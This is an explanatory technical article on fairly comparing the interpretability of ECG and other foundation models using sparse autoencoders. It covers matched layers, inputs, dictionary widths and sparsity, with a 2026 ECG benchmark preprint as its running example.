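# Comparing the Interpretability of Foundation Models Fairly

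## What is compared, and how a sparse autoencoder measures it

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data, mostly without human labels, that other people then reuse for many tasks. Language models are the most familiar example. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) applies the same definition to models of the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity taken with electrodes on the skin. Interpretability research tries to work out which properties of an input a model's internal numbers carry, and in what form, so that a person could inspect them.

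Several groups have recently compared models in this way. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, examined three models of the brain's electrical activity. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compared six vision models, and *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* covers three models of single-cell data. All of them used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few learned directions. The single-cell work found that models with different training and architecture encode information differently. The models may well differ in this way, but two SAEs with different settings can also give different results for the same model, so a fair comparison has to separate these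 two sources of difference.

### Activations, and why one coordinate is rarely one concept

A foundation model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of *d* numbers called the activation. *Learning General Representation of 12-Lead Electrocardiogram with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Kim, 2024) describes a typical model, ECG-JEPA. Its encoder produces one vector for each short patch of the recording, then averages these vectors into 768 numbers for the whole ECG. The model's weights stay frozen during an interpretability comparison, so the same recording always gives the same 768 numbers.

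Each of the *d* positions is a native coordinate. Activations in language models mostly can't be read one coordinate at a time, as they could be in a model that kept heart rate in one coordinate and the width of the main spike in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that single neurons often activate in several unrelated contexts, which researchers call polysemanticity. One hypothesized cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has coordinates and so gives each concept a direction in the space instead of its own coordinate. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so any further ones must overlap.

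For example, two dimensions can represent three concepts A, B and C if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A reading of −0.5 on the first coordinate could mean B or C, and no single coordinate stands for any one concept. The full vector still identifies the concept as long as only one is present. If B and C occur together, their directions add up to (−1, 0), which is A's direction with the sign reversed. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts rarely occur together. An SAE relies on this assumption when it searches for a larger set of directions, only a few of which are needed for each input.

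Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea on small language models. They had a language model describe each direction from examples of text that activated it, then predict from the description how strongly other text would activate it. A direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored higher on average than native coordinates, random directions and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis, two classical statistical methods. But the first five features in one layer scored anywhere from −0.11 to 0.57, and the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. Results about text also don't necessarily carry over to heart signals. In the ECG comparison used as the running example below, the best native coordinate tracks the average concept more closely than the best SAE feature does.

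### How the SAE is built

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation **x** into *N* feature values, and the decoder tries to rebuild **x** from them. In a notation close to that of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

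*N* is the dictionary width, and the ratio *N*/*d* is the expansion factor *E*. The function σ makes most feature values zero and the rest positive. Column *j* of the decoder matrix is feature *j*'s direction, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the active features' directions. A feature here consists of an activation value and a direction.

Training minimises a loss of the form

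$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second penalises codes that use many features. Without some such limit, an SAE with at least as many features as coordinates could copy the activation more or less directly, which would reveal nothing about it. The third term gives a training signal to dead features, which never or almost never activate and would otherwise lack one. It trains a group of them, usually 512, to reconstruct the error left by the active features.

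Early SAEs used the sum of the feature values as the penalty *S*. This has a side effect: it also shrinks the values of features that ought to be active. The TopK design drops the penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest values for each input. That fixes the number of active features exactly, but it fixes it at the same number for every input, however simple or complicated. BatchTopK relaxes the rule by giving the budget to the batch as a whole. One training step runs as follows:

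1. Compute the encoder's output for all *n* activations in the batch, which gives a table of *n* × *N* values.
2. Find the *n* × *k* largest values in the entire table.
3. Set all the others to zero.
4. Decode each row and measure its squared distance from the original activation.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce that distance (plus the auxiliary term for dead features), and move on to the next batch.

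A small invented example shows the difference from TopK. Let activations have two coordinates and let the SAE have four features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. The batch holds two inputs, P = (3, 2) and Q = (0.5, −1), and *k* = 1. The encoder's output before selection is then:

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
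|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| Q | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The budget is 2 × 1 = 2 values, and the two largest in the table, 3 and 2, both belong to P. BatchTopK therefore rebuilds P perfectly and rebuilds Q as (0, 0), for a total squared error of 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. TopK would give each input one feature, rebuilding P as (3, 0), with an error of 4, and Q as (0, −1), with an error of 0.25, for a total of 4.25. Both rules use one active feature per input on average, but BatchTopK has a much lower error here because P needs two. However, it leaves Q with no active features, which matters when the inputs are patients.

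Q lost its feature only because it happened to share a batch with P. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training. They average the smallest surviving value from each of a number of batches and use the result as a fixed threshold θ. A feature then counts as active if its value reaches θ, whatever else is in the batch. (If the table above were the only batch, θ would be 2.) The number of active features still varies a lot between inputs. In one of their language-model SAEs, it ranged from one to more than 80.

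BatchTopK is attractive for comparing models mainly because the researcher sets the average number of active features directly. JumpReLU, a rival design, learns a separate threshold for each feature and controls sparsity indirectly, through a penalty that the researcher has to tune. Bussmann and colleagues point out that an earlier evaluation of JumpReLU compared SAEs with clearly different sparsity levels. In both language models they tested, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK. It also outperformed JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU but was mostly worse at preserving the model's own predictions. They did not test whether people find the resulting features easier to understand.

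### A new instrument for every model

An SAE trained on one model does not work on another. Even if both models have 768 coordinates, coordinate 12 in one has no relation to coordinate 12 in the other. So in a comparison, each layer of each model gets its own SAE, trained from scratch. Every score therefore depends on both the model and the SAE. If model A scores 0.33 and model B scores 0.30, the difference may arise because A represents concepts more cleanly, or because A's SAE had a wider dictionary or a more favorable random initialization.

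The settings of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can change how many directions it recovers, even when the underlying structure stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on synthetic data built from 128 known directions. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with a budget of 20 active features and 23.4% with a budget of 50. In a real model the true directions are unknown, so a researcher who looks for a concept and fails to find it cannot tell straight away why. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that the fault may lie in the chosen representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data, or the procedure that computes the feature values.

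The standard tests for SAEs were not designed to compare models either. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for language-model SAEs, caution that most of their metrics are meant for comparing different SAEs on the same model. For example, targeted probe perturbation removes features and measures how far the accuracy of a simple classifier falls. The classifier starts from a much lower accuracy in a model with random weights, so an equal fall does not mean the same thing as in a trained model. The metrics can also be noisy within a single model. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the same suite, partly by rerunning its metrics with new random seeds on a fixed SAE, and advises against using two of them, including targeted probe perturbation.

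The usual remedy is to compare SAEs in matched blocks. A matched block contains one SAE per model, all with the same relative depth (how far through its own model the layer sits), dictionary width, active budget and training seed, so that only the model differs. This removes the crudest unfairness, but some may remain because the same setting may not suit every model equally well. For example, a budget of 96 active features might be generous for one model and tight for another. Models are therefore compared over a range of settings to check whether their order holds.

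### What the scores measure

Reconstruction fidelity is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE's output reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

where x̄ is the mean activation. In the example with P and Q the denominator is 7.625, so BatchTopK reaches an *R*² of about 0.84 and TopK about 0.44. A high value means that a few features at a time are enough to rebuild most of what varies in the activations. It carries no information about whether any of those features corresponds to something a cardiologist would recognise.

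Single-feature accessibility is how well a single feature tracks a concept. For each concept on a fixed list, the researcher finds the feature whose value correlates most strongly with it on training data, then measures that feature's absolute correlation |*r*| with the concept on held-out patients. Coverage is the fraction of concepts for which |*r*| passes a threshold. ECG-InterpBench, the running example, sets the threshold at 0.20, which is lenient because a feature at that level accounts for 4% of the concept's variance.

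Cross-seed reproducibility is whether a second training run would give the same results. To test it, the researcher trains SAEs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random initialisation and the data order. The researcher then checks whether individual decoder directions match between runs or, less strictly, whether the selected directions together span the same subspace. If neither holds, a "heart-rate feature" may be an accident of one run, however good it looks in that run.

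Task accuracy is separate from all of these. Al-Masud and colleagues tested eight ECG models on 26 clinical tasks and also compared their internal representations. Models with similar accuracy had markedly different internal structure. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise argues that performance alone cannot establish how general or informative an ECG model's representations are, or how robust they are to shifts in the data.

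Linear probing comes closer. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that can use a weighted sum of all *d* coordinates, so it measures whether information about a concept is linearly available in the activation as a whole. A probe could predict a concept very well even if the concept is spread over all 768 coordinates and no single feature tracks it. The choice of readout can also change how models rank. Al-Masud and colleagues found that one model, ST-MEM, ranked among the best with a linear readout but not with a small attention-based readout on the same frozen weights.

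Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that most influenced one prediction, such as the stretch of an ECG behind a diagnosis. They do not describe how the model represents things in general. With some methods, the maps also depend partly on something other than what the model learned. When van der Harst randomised the weights of models, the maps' correlation with the originals fell quickly, as it should, but for these methods it never reached zero.

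SAE scores also have a large gap, because a feature can follow heart rate closely without the model using that feature for anything. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish an interpretable feature from a faithful account of the model's computation. Showing that an account is faithful requires evidence from interventions.

### The running example: ECG-InterpBench

ECG-InterpBench, a preprint Duan and Qiu posted in July 2026, compares six frozen ECG models at five relative depths, using five dictionary widths from 768 to 24,576 features and three training seeds. Each of the 75 resulting configurations is a matched block of six SAEs, one per model, for a total of 450. Every audited layer has *d* = 768, so equal expansion factors also mean equal dictionary widths.

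The main data are the 21,799 recordings of PTB-XL, a public ECG collection. Most of the 49 concepts are simple measurements of the waveform, such as how fast the ventricles beat, the duration of the QRS complex (the main spike) or the presence of a P wave (the small bump before it). Duan and Qiu then repeated the full analysis, with 450 new SAEs, on 100,000 ECGs from 48,491 patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG, a hospital database that requires credentialed access. No patient's recordings appear in both the training and test sets.

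The repeat is a weaker test of accessibility than one might expect from its 100,000 recordings. Only 54,591 of them have complete measurements, and the repeat uses only seven concepts: heart rate, QRS duration, the PR interval, a QT-like interval, and the amplitudes of the R wave, the ST segment and the T wave. A single SAE's coverage can therefore change only in steps of 14 percentage points, compared with 2 points on PTB-XL.

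This paper is a recent preprint, published before peer review, and it covers only one kind of signal, so its numbers should count as provisional. But Duan and Qiu released their code and the scores of the individual SAEs, and anyone can rerun the PTB-XL half of the study.

The six models learned from ECGs in different ways. Most hide, or mask, part of the signal during pretraining and predict something about it. ST-MEM (Na, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Guiding Masked Representation Learning to Capture Spatio-Temporal Relationship of Electrocardiogram*) reconstructs the hidden signal itself. CSFM (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Sensing Cardiac Health Across Scenarios and Devices*) masks ECGs, optical pulse recordings and text reports together. ECG-JEPA predicts how a second "teacher" network represents the hidden patches. According to *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular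 Intelligence* (2026), HuBERT-ECG predicts which cluster the hidden part belongs to, and ECG-FM combines masking with a contrastive objective, which pulls the representations of related inputs together and pushes unrelated ones apart. CARDIAC-FM (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on a contrastive objective and pairs each ECG with an MRI scan of the heart.

| Model | Pretraining type | Pretraining data | Benchmark data among them |
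|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | Contrastive, ECG with heart MRI | 57,609 ECG–MRI pairs | None |
| CSFM | Masked modelling of signals and text | About 1.7 million people | MIMIC-IV-ECG |
| ECG-FM | Masking plus contrastive | 1.5 million ECGs | PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG |
| ECG-JEPA | Prediction of a teacher's representations | 174,000 ECGs | None |
| HuBERT-ECG | Masked cluster prediction | 9.1 million ECGs | PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG |
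| ST-MEM | Masked reconstruction | 174,000 ECGs | None |

The last column, which is based on the pretraining sets that Al-Masud and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues report, is a reason for some caution about the repeat on MIMIC-IV-ECG. Half of the models were pretrained on data from that database, so for them the repeat is not external validation, although Duan and Qiu describe it that way. CSFM's pretraining also used the machine-written reports that accompany the recordings. The test patients are kept out of the SAEs' training, but the frozen models may have already trained on their ECGs. It is hard to guess whether this helps the three models on any of the scores, and matching the SAEs does not control for it.

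## Matching the layers and the inputs

SAE scores vary a great deal between layers, so a matched block fixes relative depth. Duan and Qiu averaged validation *R*² over their six ECG models and five dictionary widths. The mean is 0.978 at the first state, about 0.937 at relative depths 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.962 at the last state. (A state is an activation that a model's released code makes available, usually one per layer.) The fall of 0.041 from the first state to the middle is ten times the gap between ECG-FM and CARDIAC-FM, whose overall test scores are 0.940 and 0.936. A researcher who compared CARDIAC-FM's first layer with ECG-FM's middle layer would probably rank CARDIAC-FM higher.

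Other scores follow different curves. These are the averages over the six models on MIMIC-IV-ECG, where accessibility and coverage rest on only seven concepts:

| Relative depth | *R*² | Accessibility | Coverage | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.986 | 0.295 | 0.640 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 0.973 | 0.297 | 0.662 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.298 | 0.689 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.959 | 0.289 | 0.692 | 19% |
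| 1 | 0.973 | 0.252 | 0.546 | 30% |

No depth is best on every score. The first state gives the highest *R*² but leaves more than half of the features dead. Accessibility changes little until the middle of the model and then drops.

### The layer rule

For a model with *L* states, numbered from 0, Duan and Qiu turn a target relative depth *q* into a layer by rounding to the nearest one:

$$\ell(q) = \left\lfloor q(L-1) + \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

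CSFM has six states and the other five models have twelve. At *q* = 0.5, the bracket is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 for CSFM and 5.5 + 0.5 = 6 for the others. The actual depth, ℓ/(*L* − 1), is 3/5 = 0.60 for CSFM and 6/11 ≈ 0.545 for the others.

| Target *q* | Layer of 6 | Realised depth | Layer of 12 | Realised depth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.200 | 3 | 0.273 | 0.073 |
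| 0.5 | 3 | 0.600 | 6 | 0.545 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.800 | 8 | 0.727 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The leftover mismatch is larger at the quarter points than in the middle, but it probably does little harm here. If CSFM followed the average *R*² curve, a rough interpolation suggests that the gaps would raise its mean score by about 0.002. The next model above it scores 0.008 higher and the next below scores 0.024 lower, so the rounding doesn't determine CSFM's rank. Using layers 0, 2, 7, 9 and 11 of the twelve-state models would halve the worst gap to 0.036, because those layers lie closer to the depths that CSFM reaches.

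The rule fails for very shallow models. SleepFM, one of the three EEG models that Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues studied, has only three layers. Five target depths would map to layers 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so two of the five would be repeats. At *q* = 0.25, SleepFM's realised depth would be 0.5, compared with 0.24 for the 22-layer model in the same study.

What counts as a layer is also partly a convention. The state counts in the ECG study include boundary states that the released extraction code happens to index. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts depth in functional units such as transformer blocks. A comparison should report the convention and the realised depths along with *q*.

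### Other ways to choose layers

The simplest alternative is to use only the last layer. Colin and colleagues did this for their six vision models because they wanted a general score for each model and were focusing on foundation models. A good practical reason for this choice is that the final representation is usually what other people reuse. But their definition of "last" varied by type of model. They used the penultimate layer's output for supervised models, the last layer's output for the DINO models, and the vision encoder's output for models trained on images with text.

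The choice can change the result completely. Duan and Qiu report how well the best native coordinate tracks the 49 PTB-XL concepts, both averaged over five depths and at the last layer alone. (Native coordinates need no SAE, so nothing about dictionary training can explain the differences.)

| Model | Mean \|*r*\| over five depths | Rank | Mean \|*r*\| at last layer | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
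| ECG-JEPA | 0.421 | 1 | 0.438 | 1 |
| ECG-FM | 0.385 | 2 | 0.317 | 4 |
| ST-MEM | 0.379 | 3 | 0.389 | 2 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.377 | 4 | 0.292 | 6 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.325 | 5 | 0.292 | 5 |
| CSFM | 0.301 | 6 | 0.332 | 3 |

CSFM moves from last place to third, and CARDIAC-FM moves from fourth to last. ECG-JEPA leads either way, so its position is more believable than any other in the table.

A researcher could instead choose each model's best layer. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer with seven expansion factors, then picked the combination that maximized the share of features tied to a single concept minus the share of dead features. They considered only layers where the concepts of interest reached statistical significance. This method suits someone who has already chosen a model and wants the best place to inspect it. It is a flawed way to compare models because there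 are 22 × 7 = 154 combinations to try for the 22-layer model and only 21 for the three-layer model. With noisy scores, the best of 154 tends to beat the best of 21 even when the models are equally good. Choosing on validation patients and reporting on test patients removes this inflation from the reported score, but the researcher still has more options to choose from for the deeper model.

Another option is to let the activations decide, by pairing layers that represent the same inputs most similarly. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Give *n* inputs to both models, put the activations in the rows of two matrices *X* and *Y*, and subtract each column's mean. In the linear form that *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses,

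$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. The two models may have different numbers of coordinates, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of activations changes nothing.

Suppose a model gives four ECGs the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second model whose activations are the same four points rotated by 45 degrees has a CKA of 1 with the first model. A third model that keeps only the first coordinate has a CKA of 4/(√8 × 2) ≈ 0.71 with the first.

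The example also shows why CKA can't be used as an interpretability score. If a concept equals the first coordinate, that coordinate tracks it perfectly in the first model. After the rotation, no single coordinate correlates with it above 0.71, although the two models are still identical under CKA. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA does not identify which features two models share. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) adds, citing earlier work, that superposition can distort such measures. Pairing layers by similarity also biases a comparison towards the places where the models differ least. With six models, the layers that best match a layer in one model may not be the best matches for each other.

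The last option is to measure and publish the whole depth profile. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) does this for a single sleep model, with SAEs at seven depths. The ECG study used five depths per model, which is coarser but still shows the curve and allows an average. Because the average gives equal weight to layers that few people would use, the last layer should have its own column next to it.

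### Does equal depth mean equal progress?

Layers at the same relative depth, such as 0.75, aren't necessarily equivalent, because two models may reach the same stage of processing at different points. A model trained to reconstruct a hidden signal may need its final layers to convert its representations back towards the raw waveform, while one trained to match ECGs with heart scans does not.

Most of the evidence comes from language models, where matching layers by relative depth works rather well. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, gave 2,048 web texts to 24 models and recorded which ten texts had the activations nearest to each text's at each layer. Layers at corresponding depths agreed most on these neighbors, and the pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025),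 in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, took two separately trained models of different depths and tested how well a linear map could predict any given layer of the deeper model from any given layer of the shallower one. Layers with the same relative depth mapped best to each other.

In the newest and most direct test, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) predicted one model's activations from another's across 42 ordered pairs. For each of several ways to match the layers, they counted how often the predicted activation was the closest one to the true activation. For models of similar size, this happened 92% of the time with relative depth and 46% with a mapping based on CKA. The CKA mapping blends all the source layers, which may be part of why it did so badly, so the result doesn't rule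 out better uses of CKA. A learned mapping reached 97%. It stayed mostly near the relative-depth line but used a band of neighbouring layers, and it helped most when the models came from different families.

So layers in different models do correspond, but not always at the same relative depth. In Wolfram and Schein's opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of the ten nearest neighbours of one text. The models have 32 and 42 layers, so the relative depths are about 0.31 and 0.48. A change of architecture can move corresponding layers further apart. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a language model with an added lookup memory whose layer 5 is most similar, by CKA, to about layer 12 of the baseline without it. *ROCKET* (2026) compares a robot-control model with a vision model called VGGT and finds the greatest similarity in VGGT's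 shallow layers, which is hard to reconcile with any simple depth rule.

There is little evidence from SAEs themselves. *Towards Universality* (2024) describes SAEs with 24,576 features trained after every block of a 12-block Pythia model and a 24-block Mamba model, both with *d* = 768. The ECG study has the same activation size, and its largest dictionary has the same width. According to Wolfram and Schein, *Towards Universality* also found that layers at similar depths were more alike. None of this involves ECGs, and the six ECG models differ in training objective more than most pairs of language models do.

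One could instead align models by stage. *Convergence Without Understanding* splits each language model at the first layer where a probe predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. An ECG version might use the first layer where a probe can decode heart rate. But this would use a concept score to choose where to measure concept scores, and it would hide the fact that heart rate becomes decodable later in some models than in others.

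As I read this evidence, the better reply to the objection would be too strong if it included the claim that layers at equal depth are at the same stage of processing.

Relative depth is defensible only as a rule that researchers can fix before they see any scores and that gives every model the same number of attempts. If one model merely reaches a stage earlier than another, its published profile will show a similar curve shifted to the left. Researchers should treat a difference that appears at only one depth as a difference in timing until they also find it at neighbouring layers.

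### Matching the inputs

Even when their layers are matched, the models may receive different signals. Five of the ECG models take 12 leads (views of the heart from different electrode combinations), and ECG-JEPA takes eight. The recordings they accept range from 2,250 to 5,000 samples per lead. Duan and Qiu kept each model's released input path for the main benchmark because that is how people use the models, and because a common tokenizer would be untrained. The tokenizer cuts a recording into pieces for the model. In the EEG study, each model also kept its released input path, with recordings resampled to 128 Hz for one model and 200 Hz for the other two.

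This leaves open whether a model scores well because of its representations or because it gets a better version of the recording. Duan and Qiu therefore repeated part of the analysis on all the PTB-XL recordings under four protocols:

1. Native: every model keeps its released input format.
2. Lead: every model gets the same eight independent leads, and the 12-lead models get the other four by calculation.
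3. Temporal: the full ten seconds go onto a common grid of 2,500 points, which is then adapted to the length each model expects.
4. Joint: both changes together.

They scored accessibility as in the main benchmark, but with native coordinates instead of SAE features. The table gives the change in mean |*r*| from the native protocol and the CKA between each model's joint and native activations.

| Model | Native input (leads × samples) | Lead | Temporal | Joint | CKA |
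|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 12 × 5,000 | 0.0000 | −0.0058 | −0.0058 | 0.991 |
| CSFM | 12 × 2,500 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −0.0004 | 1.000 |
| ECG-FM | 12 × 5,000 | 0.0000 | −0.0048 | −0.0048 | 0.997 |
| ECG-JEPA | 8 × 2,500 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.000 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 12 × 2,500 | +0.0006 | +0.0005 | +0.0006 | 1.000 |
| ST-MEM | 12 × 2,250 | 0.0000 | −0.0131 | −0.0131 | 0.770 |

The lead result was close to guaranteed, because four of the twelve standard leads are simple combinations of leads I and II (lead III, for instance, is II − I). Calculating those four gives almost the same signals as recording them, so ECG-JEPA's eight leads contain essentially all the information in the other models' twelve.

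Timing had a small but measurable effect on three models, and ST-MEM changed most. ST-MEM normally receives the central nine seconds of a recording as 2,250 points, or 250 per second. The harmonised version squeezes all ten seconds into the same number of points. At 250 points per second, a heart beating 60 times a minute then appears to beat about 67 times, and every wave appears 10% narrower. The CKA of 0.770 therefore partly reflects an input unlike the model's usual one, and the protocol meant to be fairer may be less fair to ST-MEM than the native one. ST-MEM's mean correlation still fell by only 3%, from 0.389 to 0.376.

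The order of the six models by mean correlation was the same under all four protocols. That is reassuring, though the largest change, 0.0131, is smaller than every gap between neighbouring models except the one between HuBERT-ECG and CARDIAC-FM, which were nearly tied. The main SAE accessibility scores are closer together. Their order would also survive the same changes, but nobody has shown that the changes carry over to these scores.

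The test used native coordinates at the last layer and no SAEs, so its results don't apply to reconstruction, reproducibility, or the middle layers, where the SAE scores look quite different. It also kept each model's tokenizer and patch embeddings, which may matter more than the sampling grid. In the EEG study, for example, one SleepFM activation averages over all channels, while an activation in the other two models describes a single channel for about one second. Resampling the recording would not make these activations comparable. Training 18 new SAEs on the jointly harmonised recordings, for six models at the middle depth with one dictionary width and three seeds, would at least narrow the SAE part of the gap and would take little compute.

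## Matching dictionary width, sparsity and training

Even when the layers and inputs match, the features an SAE learns depend on how many it can learn, how many can be active at once, and how much training it gets.

### What a wider dictionary finds

Experiments on language models show that a broad feature in a narrow dictionary often becomes several specific features in a wider one, which researchers call feature splitting. A dictionary of 24,576 features therefore may not contain all the features in a dictionary of 768 plus some rarer ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, which splits in a wider dictionary into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

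Feature absorption is harder to spot. A general feature is inactive on some inputs where it should be active, because a more specific feature already includes its direction. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 ECGs have a wide QRS complex, and that 50 of those 200 show complete left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that always widens the QRS. A dictionary without absorption would use two features for these 50 ECGs, one for the wide QRS and one for the block. But if the block feature's direction also includes the wide-QRS direction, one active feature is enough, and training with a limit on active features favors using just one. The wide-QRS feature is then active on only 150 of the 200 ECGs.

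Both effects lower single-feature accessibility. If a share *p* of the ECGs have the concept, and a feature is simply on or off and is active on a share *q* of the ECGs, all of which have the concept, their correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}}$$

Absorption in the example (*p* = 0.20, *q* = 0.15) lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.84. If the wide-QRS feature instead splits into equal parts that never overlap, the best part has a correlation of 0.67 with two parts, 0.46 with four and 0.29 with ten. The dictionary still contains all the information about QRS width, and a probe that reads every feature would find it. Coverage wouldn't fall, because even 0.29 passes the 0.20 threshold.

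Leask and colleagues studied width using eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if a feature adds information the narrower SAE lacked, and rises if the feature mostly duplicates what is already there. Cosine similarity between decoder directions predicts the outcome fairly well, and features whose closest match in the narrower SAE has a similarity below 0.7 tend to reduce the error.

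By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure". When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width, only 6% of features had no counterpart, so most of the 43% comes from the change in width rather than the randomness of training. Adding the unmatched features to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

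Wider dictionaries can also merge features that narrower ones keep separate. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one at a time, which is sparser but adds no information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. A language model given only descriptions of these smaller features picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the smaller features accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the result doesn't show that wide dictionaries merely recombine the features of narrow ones.

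SAE design also matters. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, separate features better than other designs, and that their advantage grows with scale. Matching widths therefore doesn't make a comparison fair if the SAEs differ in design.

The ECG results fit this picture only in part. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, Duan and Qiu report that mean accessibility falls from 0.299 at *E* = 1 to 0.281 at *E* = 4, and coverage falls from 0.710 to 0.624. Splitting would produce such a drop, but it should also produce further drops at larger widths, and accessibility stays between 0.281 and 0.284 up to *E* = 32. The smallest dictionary is also unusually dense, with an average of 96 of its 768 features active, or one in eight. The drop may come from this density as much as from the width.

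### Why not use each model's best width?

Leask and colleagues advise choosing a width that suits the task, which is sensible for work on one model but a poor way to compare models. If model A does best with 768 features and model B with 24,576, the comparison sets A's broad features against B's narrow ones. The choice of width would also depend on the concept list. When Leask and colleagues used single features to predict labels in eight text datasets, the relation between width and accuracy varied across the datasets.

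Reporting each model's best score across widths also favors models with noisier scores, even when every model is tested at the same number of widths. Suppose a model is equally good at all five widths and its five scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ. Its best score will exceed the true value by about 1.16σ on average. That is about 0.012 for a model with σ = 0.010 and about 0.002 for one with σ = 0.002. Noise alone therefore gives the first model an advantage of about 0.01, which is half the gap in accessibility between ECG-JEPA (0.351) and ECG-FM (0.331).

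### Equal expansion or equal width

Giving every model the same widths sounds simple, but it works cleanly only if their activations have the same size. If one model has 384 coordinates and another has 768, the researcher has to choose between equal expansion factors and equal dictionary widths:

| Rule | *N* for *d* = 384 | *N* for *d* = 768 | *E* for *d* = 384 | *E* for *d* = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
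| Equal *E* | 3,840 | 7,680 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal *N*, small | 3,840 | 3,840 | 10 | 5 |
| Equal *N*, large | 7,680 | 7,680 | 20 | 10 |

The vision study by Colin and colleagues used an expansion factor of *E* = 10 for every model, which gave the small supervised model, ViT-S, 3,840 features and the other five models 7,680 each. Every model had an active budget of 38 features, so sparsity differed by both measures despite the equal expansion factor. The budget was 9.9% of the number of coordinates for ViT-S and 4.9% for the others, and 1.0% of the dictionary for ViT-S and 0.5% for the others.

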